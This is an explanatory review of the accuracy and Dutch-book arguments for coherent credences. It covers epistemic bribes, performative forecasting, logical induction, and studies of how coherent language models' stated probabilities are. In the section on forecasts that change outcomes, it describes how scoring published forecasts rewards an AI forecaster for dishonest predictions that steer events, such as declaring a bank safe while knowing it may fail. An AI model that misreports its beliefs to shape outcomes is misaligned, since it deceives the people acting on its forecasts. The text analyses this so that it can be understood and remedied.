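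Joyce and Pettigrew accept that dominance arguments apply only where credences don't influence the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with a mind reader who controls whether X is true. If someone has credences of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, the mind reader makes X true, and the penalty is only 0.05. If they have any other credences, the mind reader makes X false when their credence in X is above one half and true otherwise. Joyce and Pettigrew agree that the incoherent pair, 0.8 and 0.1, is the only rationally permissible one. This seems a tolerable concession, since beliefs about subjects such as the weather or George Eliot's novels mostly don't affect whether they are true.

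### Buying accuracy with a false belief

Hilary Greaves's best-known case, also from 2013, concerns coherent credences. Emily can clearly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she has credence 1 that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best option is then to have credence 1/2 that each will appear, for a total Brier penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead has credence 0 that the first child is there, all ten will come out, and she can have credence 1 that each will. Her total penalty is then 1, all of it from her credence about the child in front of her.

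Greaves argued that a theory on which believers should pursue accuracy implies that Emily should take this "epistemic bribe", even though denying what she sees is plainly irrational. Neither dominance theorem rules this out, because the eleven claims are logically independent and so both sets of credences are coherent.

Emily can also make more money by taking the bribe. Suppose someone offers her, for each child, a ticket that pays $2 if that child is outside, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. If she believes what she sees, she expects to make $1 on the visible child and 25 cents on each of the other ten, or $3.50 in total. If she takes the bribe, she turns down the ticket on the visible child but buys the other ten at any price, and expects to make $10. Betting therefore gives her no principled reason to refuse the bribe.

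Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that Greaves confuses two kinds of evaluation. An act is good if it changes the world in ways the agent wants, but a belief state is good if it fits the world as it is. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective writes down everything a man buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the record, and changing what the man buys would not correct it. Adopting the false belief may be the best act for someone who wants only accuracy. But once Emily has credence 0 that there is a child before her, she should think that credence 1 would be more accurate, given how things now stand. They call a believer epistemically irrational if she ought to prefer another belief state to her own in this way, and Emily avoids this only if she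 believes that the child is there.

This gives the intuitive verdict, but it weakens the link between rational belief and the pursuit of accuracy, since Emily must pass up a way to be more accurate overall. Konek and Levinstein answer by comparing that way of gaining accuracy to buying a partner socks for their birthday and slipping them a pill that makes them want socks. The gift matches the desire, but not in the right way. They also accept that some situations leave no rational option. If Alice's credence in her promotion is below one half, she should prefer credence 1, and otherwise credence 0, so every credence she could have is irrational.

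Caie and Selim Berker go further and think such cases defeat the accuracy argument for coherence. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that the literature confuses two projects, and that propriety cannot be true in epistemic decision theory as they understand it. Emily's case shows why someone might deny propriety. Before she takes the bribe, her credences are coherent and match her evidence, yet she expects to be more accurate if she changes them. A strictly proper score rules this out only if changing her credences doesn't change the chances.

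### Forecasts that change outcomes

Greaves also describes Bob, who is about to leap across a chasm and whose chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence y he has matches the chance, so Konek and Levinstein count every credence as rational. But his expected Brier penalty is y(1 − y), which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. If he chose his credence to minimize this penalty, he would choose to be certain of either success or failure.

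Public forecasts can have similar effects. A forecast that a bank will fail may frighten its depositors, and a forecast of an easy election victory may keep voters at home. Suppose that a forecast of p makes the probability of the event f(p). An honest forecast is then one that remains correct after publication, so that p = f(p). Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², and its slope is

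2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

At an honest forecast, the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if the forecast is exactly one half or a small change in it would have no effect on the event. Otherwise, a forecaster whose honest forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1 can improve its expected score by changing the forecast slightly. Bob's new forecast would still be honest, because every forecast of his leap is. But when only one forecast is honest, any such change makes the forecast dishonest.

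The distortion can be large. Suppose a bank's probability of failure is 0.2 plus half of the published forecast. The honest forecast is 0.4, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 0 lowers both the probability of failure and the expected penalty to 0.2. This is the lowest possible expected penalty, so the forecaster does best by reporting that the bank can't fail while knowing that it has a 0.2 probability of failing. Under the log score, a forecast of 0 is no longer best, because the penalty is infinite if the bank fails. But the best forecast is still dishonest, at about 0.18, which makes the probability of failure about 0.29.

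Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that the report with the best expected score for such a forecast is generally dishonest. With only two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecast's influence, they could design scores whose best reports are as close to honest as desired. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

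Another remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. Following Konek and Levinstein's way of evaluating states, it can treat the probability produced by its last forecast as fixed and use that probability as its next forecast. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches the honest forecast of 0.4. The method doesn't always converge. In Alice's case, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because no forecast of her promotion remains correct once she believes it.

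A strictly proper scoring rule rewards an AI system for honest forecasts when developers train it on events that its forecasts could not have affected. If they instead score published forecasts that people act on, the rule also rewards forecasts that make events easier to predict.

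## Coherence for reasoners with limited computation

A coherent agent cannot be uncertain about arithmetic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible outcome, so the only coherent credence in that claim is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly assign a credence of 0.1, but this is irrational on both foundations. A bookmaker who knows the digit can guarantee that the agent loses, and because only one outcome is possible, the correct credence accuracy-dominates every other.

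This problem has been known since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good recognized it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that de Finetti's betting test requires logical omniscience, since a bookmaker can exploit an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. No real agent is logically omniscient, so defenders of either foundation have to say what they require of real agents instead.

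### Which outcomes count as possible

Coherence requires less of an agent when more outcomes count as possible. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that a program will print 0 and 0.6 that it will print 1. If the agent hasn't noticed that the program prints only one number, it has no reason to exclude the outcome in which both claims are true. All four combinations of truth values are then possible, and every pair of credences is coherent. Once the agent notices, it can exclude that outcome, and its credences must add up to at most 1. After it runs the program, only one outcome remains possible, so its credence in each claim must be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

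In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed using this freedom to help limited reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues describe his approach as one where an agent need not respect an entailment until it has worked through the proof. They object that this leaves open what the agent's credences should be before then, when it may already suspect the entailment holds.

Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, argues that the freedom to choose the set of possible states undermines both foundations. Each theorem concerns what is guaranteed, meaning what happens in every possible state. If the states are all the metaphysically possible worlds, anyone less than certain that George Orwell is Eric Blair is open to a Dutch book, because both names refer to the same man. If the states are the ways things might be for all the agent knows, the same person may be safe. If the states are only the worlds in which the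 agent has its actual credences, an agent unsure of its own credences faces a sure loss, because a bookmaker can bet with it about them. Under the test from Mahtani's earlier work, which lets the meaning of every non-logical word vary, a credence of 0.1 in the claim about π is coherent, since "7" could have named another number. But to be coherent, the agent must still recognise every logical truth, however long.

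Mahtani sees no good way to choose the set of states. If agents counted as irrational whenever they were exploitable on some choice of states, nearly everyone would be irrational, because the actual world could be the only state. Nobody would be irrational if the test required exploitability on every choice. Accepting all the verdicts, each with its own sense of "irrational", would make the word meaningless. The remaining option is to pick one set of states, and she thinks our only reason for picking it would be that the agents exploitable on it are those we already consider irrational. She concludes that neither theorem can justify any principle of rationality.

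This objection is serious for anyone who thinks a sure loss reveals a fault in the beliefs themselves. It has less force against the practical version of the betting argument, because what an agent's opponents can prove is a matter of fact, and an agent that wants to keep its money has a reason to care about it regardless of any prior view about who is irrational.

### The cost of checking

Even when everyone agrees on which outcomes are possible, there may be too many to examine. Andrews notes that a computer can find the best Dutch book in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of outcomes and claims. But each additional basic claim can double the number of outcomes, so thirty unrelated claims produce more than a billion.

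Dragonevskiy cites results from 1988 and 1991 showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether credences in compound claims are coherent. If the credences are coherent, there is a proof that is quick to check. But a method that efficiently decided every case could also be used to solve many other problems efficiently, and nobody has found an efficient method for those. For n coherent credences, the proof can be a list of at most n + 1 outcomes with suitable weights, and the difficulty is in finding that list. For example, an agent that is certain of several compound claims is coherent only if some outcome makes them all true, and deciding whether such an outcome exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

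Arithmetic is harder still, because no program can decide for every sentence whether the axioms prove it.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit what the bettors can compute. They imagine a market that trades shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The shares work like the one-dollar tickets in the betting argument. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. The price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence that day.

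Meanwhile, a slow process produces a growing list of theorems, as a community of mathematicians might by adding machine-checked proofs to a database. On any day, a plausible world is an assignment of true or false to each sentence that agrees with every theorem listed so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Some plausible worlds contradict arithmetic in ways that nobody has proved yet. The possible outcomes are therefore those that the proofs so far leave open, as in the example of the program that prints a number.

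A trader is a strategy that places orders each day, with sizes that vary continuously with the prices. It is efficiently computable if a program can compute the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day in every world that is plausible that day. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

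Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on the tenth day, the trader has risked only $4.50 by then on shares that might have been worthless. From that day on, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list of theorems, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

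A single sure loss is enough to make a reasoner incoherent by the ordinary Dutch book standard, but not by this one. A reasoner fails this test only if some trader can accumulate unlimited winnings while risking a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm gives each trader budgets and scales down any order that might exceed them in a plausible world. It combines the traders into one, giving less weight to those further down its list. Each day it adds another trader from the list and looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost nothing. Such prices exist because orders change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one does neither at some price in between.

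### What logical inductors achieve

Most of the proofs describe a trader who would profit if the result were false. If the price of a sentence kept rising and falling, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If the settled prices of two incompatible sentences did not add up to the price of "one or the other", a trader could wait for a proof that they are incompatible and then repeat the ordinary Dutch book every day. The prices are therefore coherent in the limit.

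That alone is a modest achievement, since a reasoner could become certain of every theorem by waiting for the proofs. The more useful results concern beliefs before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. On day n, a logical inductor's price for "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than n days. For large n, that day's prices for the three separate answers also add up to about a dollar, well before anyone knows which is right.

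When no efficient method can predict which sentences in a sequence are true, their prices approach the frequency of true sentences in the sequence. For digits far along in π, the price of "this digit is a 7" should approach 10 cents, so the right credence under this version of the betting test is 0.1.

There are also calibration results. Among the sentences in a suitable sequence that the reasoner prices near 80 cents, the proportion that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. It may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π determines whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but the reasoner looks badly calibrated at the end of a long block of true sentences.

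The criterion also applies to claims that are true only if the agent doubts them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider a series of sentences, each true exactly when its own price on a given day is below 50 cents. The prices approach 50 cents. They compare this to being asked by a friend with a brain scanner how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. The best response is to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show your confidence to be below 80%. The prices of the negations must also approach 50 cents, so the reasoner remains approximately coherent. Caie's agent, by contrast, has credence 0.5 in such a claim and 1 in its negation.

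### What the criterion does not guarantee

None of these results restricts the reasoner's credences on any particular day. If a logical inductor set every price to zero on day 23 and then carried on as before, it would still be a logical inductor, and the same is true of mistakes on any finite number of days. An evaluator with only finitely many probabilities from an AI system therefore can't show that the system violates the criterion.

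There is also no general way to calculate how long good prices will take to arrive. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether its price was still too low after the computed day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar and eventually fails a check. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

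Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use. On day n, their algorithm runs n traders and values their holdings in every plausible world, which takes far more computation than running any one of them. It also can't choose which questions to think about. With a weaker class of traders, such as those whose computing time grows only in proportion to n, the same method would produce a less capable reasoner that needs less computation. In every version, though, the criterion applies to a method of reasoning over unlimited time, so an agent can't use it to judge whether its present credences are good enough.

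### Getting closer to coherence

The accuracy argument can be adapted to limited agents by treating coherence as a matter of degree. Julia Staffel has developed an account of degrees of incoherence, and Dragonevskiy cites her 2017 paper with Glauber De Bona, "Why be (approximately) coherent?", on the benefits of reducing incoherence without eliminating it.

For the Brier score, the benefit follows from the geometry of the dominance theorem. If an agent's credences are a distance d from the nearest coherent ones, and it moves a fraction t of the way straight towards them, its total penalty falls by at least (2t − t²)d² in every outcome. Going halfway therefore gives three quarters of the gain guaranteed by the full move. For example, if an agent has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, going halfway takes them to 0.575 and 0.475. This lowers its penalty by 0.00375 whether or not it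 rains, compared with 0.005 for the full move. It also halves the arbitrage profit available to a bettor, from 0.05 to 0.025.

The direction of the change matters, however, as it did for Konek's agent with the biased coin. Lowering only the credence in rain, to 0.55, would also halve the profit, but if it rained, the penalty would rise from 0.41 to 0.4525.

An agent that can't calculate the nearest coherent credences won't know which direction is right. Dragonevskiy checks coherence in small groups of claims. He considers traders who can bet on at most k claims at a time, and those claims must be linked by an inference rule from a chosen list. With k = 2, for example, a trader can bet on a claim and its negation, and with k = 3, on two claims and their conjunction. He proves that these traders can make no guaranteed profit exactly when the agent's credences are coherent within every such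 group. For any fixed k, checking this takes polynomial time. A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three, and each group has at most eight outcomes.

Credences can pass this test and still be incoherent overall. Suppose at most one of three candidates can win an election, and an agent has credence 0.5 in each. Any two of these credences add up to 1, so a trader limited to pairs can't guarantee a profit. A trader who can bet on all three sells the agent a ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins, collects $1.50, and pays out at most $1.

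Dragonevskiy's other result concerns accuracy and applies to any closed convex set of credences that contains all the possible outcomes, such as the set of credences that are coherent within every small group. If an agent's credences lie outside the set, moving them to the nearest point in it lowers the Brier penalty in every outcome by at least the squared distance moved. The projection proof used for full coherence works here unchanged, because it does not require the set to be as small as possible.

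The table shows the total Brier penalties if the agent starts with credence 0.7 in each candidate.

| Credence in each candidate | One of the three wins | None of them wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (original) | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 (nearest that is coherent for every pair) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 (nearest that is fully coherent) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In this case, checking only pairs gives the agent most of the available improvement.

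### Do the two foundations guide a limited agent differently?

Logical induction suggests that the betting and accuracy foundations differ in how they handle limited computation. A betting test that uses bettors with limited computation separates the mistakes that a feasible opponent can find from those that none can. The accuracy dominance theorem shows only that better credences exist, and finding them may take more computation than the agent has.

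Dragonevskiy's second result removes much of this contrast. Consider the set of credences that are coherent within every group of at most k claims. Whenever a trader limited to k claims can guarantee a profit, the agent's credences lie outside this set, and moving them to the nearest point in it is certain to make them more accurate. For a fixed k, a polynomial number of linear constraints defines the set, so standard optimisation methods can find that point efficiently. An agent that cares only about accuracy can therefore use the same checks as one that wants to avoid guaranteed losses, and it also learns which way to adjust its credences.

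The result also bears on which outcomes a limited agent should count as possible. Counting too many only enlarges the set of permitted credences, so at worst the agent misses some improvements, but counting too few can make it less accurate. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.7 and 0.6 in two claims, wrongly believes that they can't both be true, and so moves to 0.55 and 0.45. If both claims are true, the move raises its penalty from 0.25 to 0.505. An agent that is unsure whether two claims are incompatible should therefore not treat them as incompatible. This argument for choosing one set of outcomes over another doesn't assume a view about which agents are irrational, but it applies only to agents that already want to be accurate.

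The theorem guarantees that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score, but the percentage of right answers can still fall. Dragonevskiy made this adjustment to a small language model's stated probabilities, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of differently worded versions of one claim. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.3 in another, so that only the second is on the right side of 0.5. Changing both to 0.6 puts both on the wrong side, but lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.90 to 0.72.

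The foundations still differ over when an agent may stop revising its credences. If no opponent can bet on more than two claims at once, an agent with credence 0.5 in each of the three candidates faces no sure loss, so the practical betting argument gives it no reason to change. Its credences are still defective by the standard of accuracy, since 1/3 in each would be more accurate whoever wins. A defender of the accuracy argument can allow the agent to stop there only by weighing the remaining improvement against the computation needed to find it, which the Brier score does not take into account.

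## How coherent the stated probabilities of current language models are

Testing a language model for coherence requires a list of its credences, and it is not obvious how to obtain one. The simplest candidate is the number the model writes when asked for a probability. Another is the probability the network gives to an answer token, such as "yes". Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that estimates a probability from the network's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text. A fourth candidate is the odds at which the model acts, such as the highest price it will pay for a bet.

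On the betting foundation, the relevant quantity is the odds a model will accept, since a bookmaker can profit only from trades the model agrees to. On the accuracy foundation, it is whichever quantity represents the world for the model, but the dominance theorem doesn't help to identify it. The choice would hardly matter if the four quantities agreed.

### Four readings of one model

The probabilities that current language models give for a statement and its negation often don't add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities in each of the 480 pairs should add up to 1. When they read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, the totals differed from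 1 by 0.293 on average and were mostly too low. When the model wrote the probabilities as numbers, the totals differed from 1 by 0.122 on average and were too high on average. The model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs according to the first-token probabilities, but in only 10 according to the written numbers. A researcher could therefore find a bias towards "no" or towards "yes" in the same model, depending on which quantity they treat as its credence.

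*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares four models' stated confidence with a calibrated measure based on token probabilities. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, but each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out right. In a model fine-tuned for forecasting, the average gap between confidence and the frequency of correct answers was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. The corresponding gaps in two general-purpose models were 0.287 and 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.255 and 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

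These results suggest that a network contains better-calibrated confidence than it reports, but the probes were trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, so a probe could correct the model's overconfidence without finding a better belief inside it. In the forecasting model, the probe was no better than the stated number at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, which fits that explanation. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was clearly better at this, so the activations contained information missing from the stated number.

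Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, also point out that probes bring in outside information, and study decisions instead. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. It did help, so the decisions reflected information missing from the stated probabilities, though the effect was small for the strongest models.

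The best evidence that a model's answers reflect a single underlying credence comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game in which players look for a hidden werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet at given odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case produced all 16 answers, with some noise. For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and the number inferred from the decisions predicted the probability answers well. These predictions ranked answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They were much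 less accurate for weaker models.

This finding is compatible with widespread incoherence, because all the questions about a case concern the same claim, such as whether a particular player is the werewolf. A model could have a stable degree of confidence in each claim, and act on it, even if its degrees of confidence in different claims are incoherent with each other. But the finding gives some reason to take stated probabilities seriously, because they measured the hidden number relatively well, especially in capable models.

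### One believer or many

Most tests of coherence ask each question in a new conversation, as different users would. It is therefore debatable whether conflicting answers come from a single believer that contradicts itself.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model's separate answers are bound to conflict, because the model selects text by how likely it is to come next. In his example, a model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about the chances of two incompatible claims, A and B.

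| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A model that always writes the most likely answer gives 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 agree on that figure. A bookmaker trading tickets that pay $100 at the model's prices can sell it one ticket on A and one on B for a total of $70, and buy a ticket on "A or B" for $30. Since A and B can't both happen, the bookmaker makes $40 whatever the outcome. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses' probabilities, and those averages are coherent.

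The example shows how a next-word predictor can be incoherent, but not that it must be. A network could calculate the average and make "21%" the most likely next token. Goldstein assumes that the model spreads its probability over several answers, with less than half on the leading hypothesis, and argues that training encourages this. That is plausible for a network that imitates many writers who disagree, but less so after further training has rewarded it for giving one good answer.

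Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid the problem within one conversation, where it can read its earlier answers. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would need one set of beliefs across all conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists for a single conversation. His argument counts only against the first. If each conversation has its own agent, giving 0.6 for rain in one and 0.5 for no rain in another is no more irrational than two people disagreeing.

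He also denies that token probabilities or internal representations are beliefs. He argues that beliefs guide action by combining with desires, whereas these quantities only make some text more likely than other text. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this objection, since the strongest models' choices shifted with the odds and costs in the prompt much as a believer's would. But those results don't show whether the beliefs belong to the model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason for a while, then started independent continuations from that point, and found that its credences changed meaningfully during the reasoning. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to an individual conversation rather than to the underlying model.

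Whether a single agent holds the beliefs stated in different conversations hardly matters for financial losses. If a company lets a model price bets in thousands of conversations, a bettor can sell the model a rain ticket in one and a no-rain ticket in another, and the company pays all the losses. The question also makes no difference when all the answers are scored together, because the dominance theorem applies to any list of numbers, whoever produced them. It does matter for the charge of irrationality, which applies only if one agent holds all the conflicting beliefs.

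### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 probabilities from fifteen models. For each of 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model answered a question about each in a separate session.

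The average arbitrage profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making Mistral Small 3.2's 14 probabilities coherent required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Its score was not far below the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 to every question. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it cannot explain even GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence.

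The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. Daily returns are hard to predict, which left little room for differences in accuracy. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, a forecaster who assumed this would expect a score of about 0.205. A model could still have been perfectly coherent, because coherence requires no insight into the market.

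Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, testing only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions about two stocks or two days together raised the profit. Part of that rise was expected, because a bettor with more bets to choose from can never do worse. They therefore compared equally sized sets of questions that did or did not break one event down completely into its parts. Profits were higher for the sets with a complete breakdown, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, so errors that looked harmless in isolation became exploitable when the related questions were included.

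Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, and some raised the profit about tenfold. The profit rose most when the user wrote "my gut says the probability is around 70%", but it also rose when the user mentioned having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. A number in the prompt could do this by pulling the probabilities of an event and its complement towards the same value. Suppose a model would otherwise give 0.6 to an event and 0.4 to its complement, and the remark pulls each answer a quarter of the way towards 0.7. The answers become 0.625 and 0.475, which add up to 1.1.

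Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent. Adding a recent news headline about the company also made them less coherent. Perhaps a fixed list gives the model the same starting point in every session, while judgment and news lead it to adjust its answers differently each time.

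### Separate and shared conversations

When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped. Pairing events with weaker logical ties made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone, so the improvement comes from showing the model questions whose answers constrain one another, not just from sharing a prompt.

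Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast in questions about world events. They started from a public set of forecasting questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes, and built 30 groups of logically related questions. Ten groups tested whether probabilities added up correctly, ten tested whether a claim ever received a higher probability than a claim it entails, and ten tested whether equivalent claims received the same probability.

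When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half the groups were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single dialogue, the overall rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell markedly for Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. These rates don't show how large the discrepancies were, and 30 groups is a small sample, but the drop is too large and consistent to dismiss. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but lack a "persistent common representation" behind their separate answers.

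Putting related questions in one request makes a model's probabilities more coherent only if the model can use the other questions when answering each one. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing text. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, less than for either reading of Qwen3.8-27B. In separate requests, its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. The 0.064 figure was the same when all ten questions about a text were sent in one request. Jev's developer has not published its architecture, but this is what one would expect if the model answered each question without reference to the others.

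### Reasoning through an unknown

The probabilities a model states in separate conversations don't always conflict by much. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, under which the probability of a claim equals its average probability across the possible states of some unknown factor, weighted by how likely each state is.

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, and the model must judge from past reports whether one newspaper, the Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate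 call and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers.

He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that a change from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. To separate unstable answers from settled disagreement, he asked some questions in three wordings. If a model's answers are only unstable, its gaps should scatter around zero as the wording changes. The persistent gap in the table estimates what remains after removing that scatter. It can be larger than the average gap because it gives more weight to large gaps and comes from a subset of the items.

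| Model | Average gap | Scatter from rewording | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

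The two most coherent models departed from coherence by less than two percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted however Potash worded the question. This persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for Gemini, Haiku, DeepSeek and, at a low level, GPT-6.1 Sol. It mostly varied in size and direction from item to item, so a constant correction would not remove it.

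Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, no model gave more coherent answers to the wording that produced more reasoning. All seven models did some reasoning, so these results don't show that a model could be coherent without it. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a forecasting model with 32 billion parameters to answer immediately, its confidence was almost the same as after reasoning, and on 67% of questions it gave the answer it reached most often after reasoning.

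The kind of problem mattered more. On the artificial problems that stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were larger when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim depended on several linked statements, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, compared with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Does coherence go with accuracy?

The earlier benchmark by Paleka and colleagues suggests that more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, with exceptions. They used ten consistency checks to test forecasting systems built on models from 2024, and compared the results with Brier scores once the outcomes were known. They used one set of questions from prediction websites and another generated from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

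| Check | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Probability of "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Probability of "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures use the log-market profit. With a second measure, based on how far a forecaster's answers depart from what random sampling would produce, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The most informative check was whether a forecaster's conditional probabilities were consistent with its other answers. The negation check is easier to pass without insight, because a forecaster who always answers 50% never fails it.

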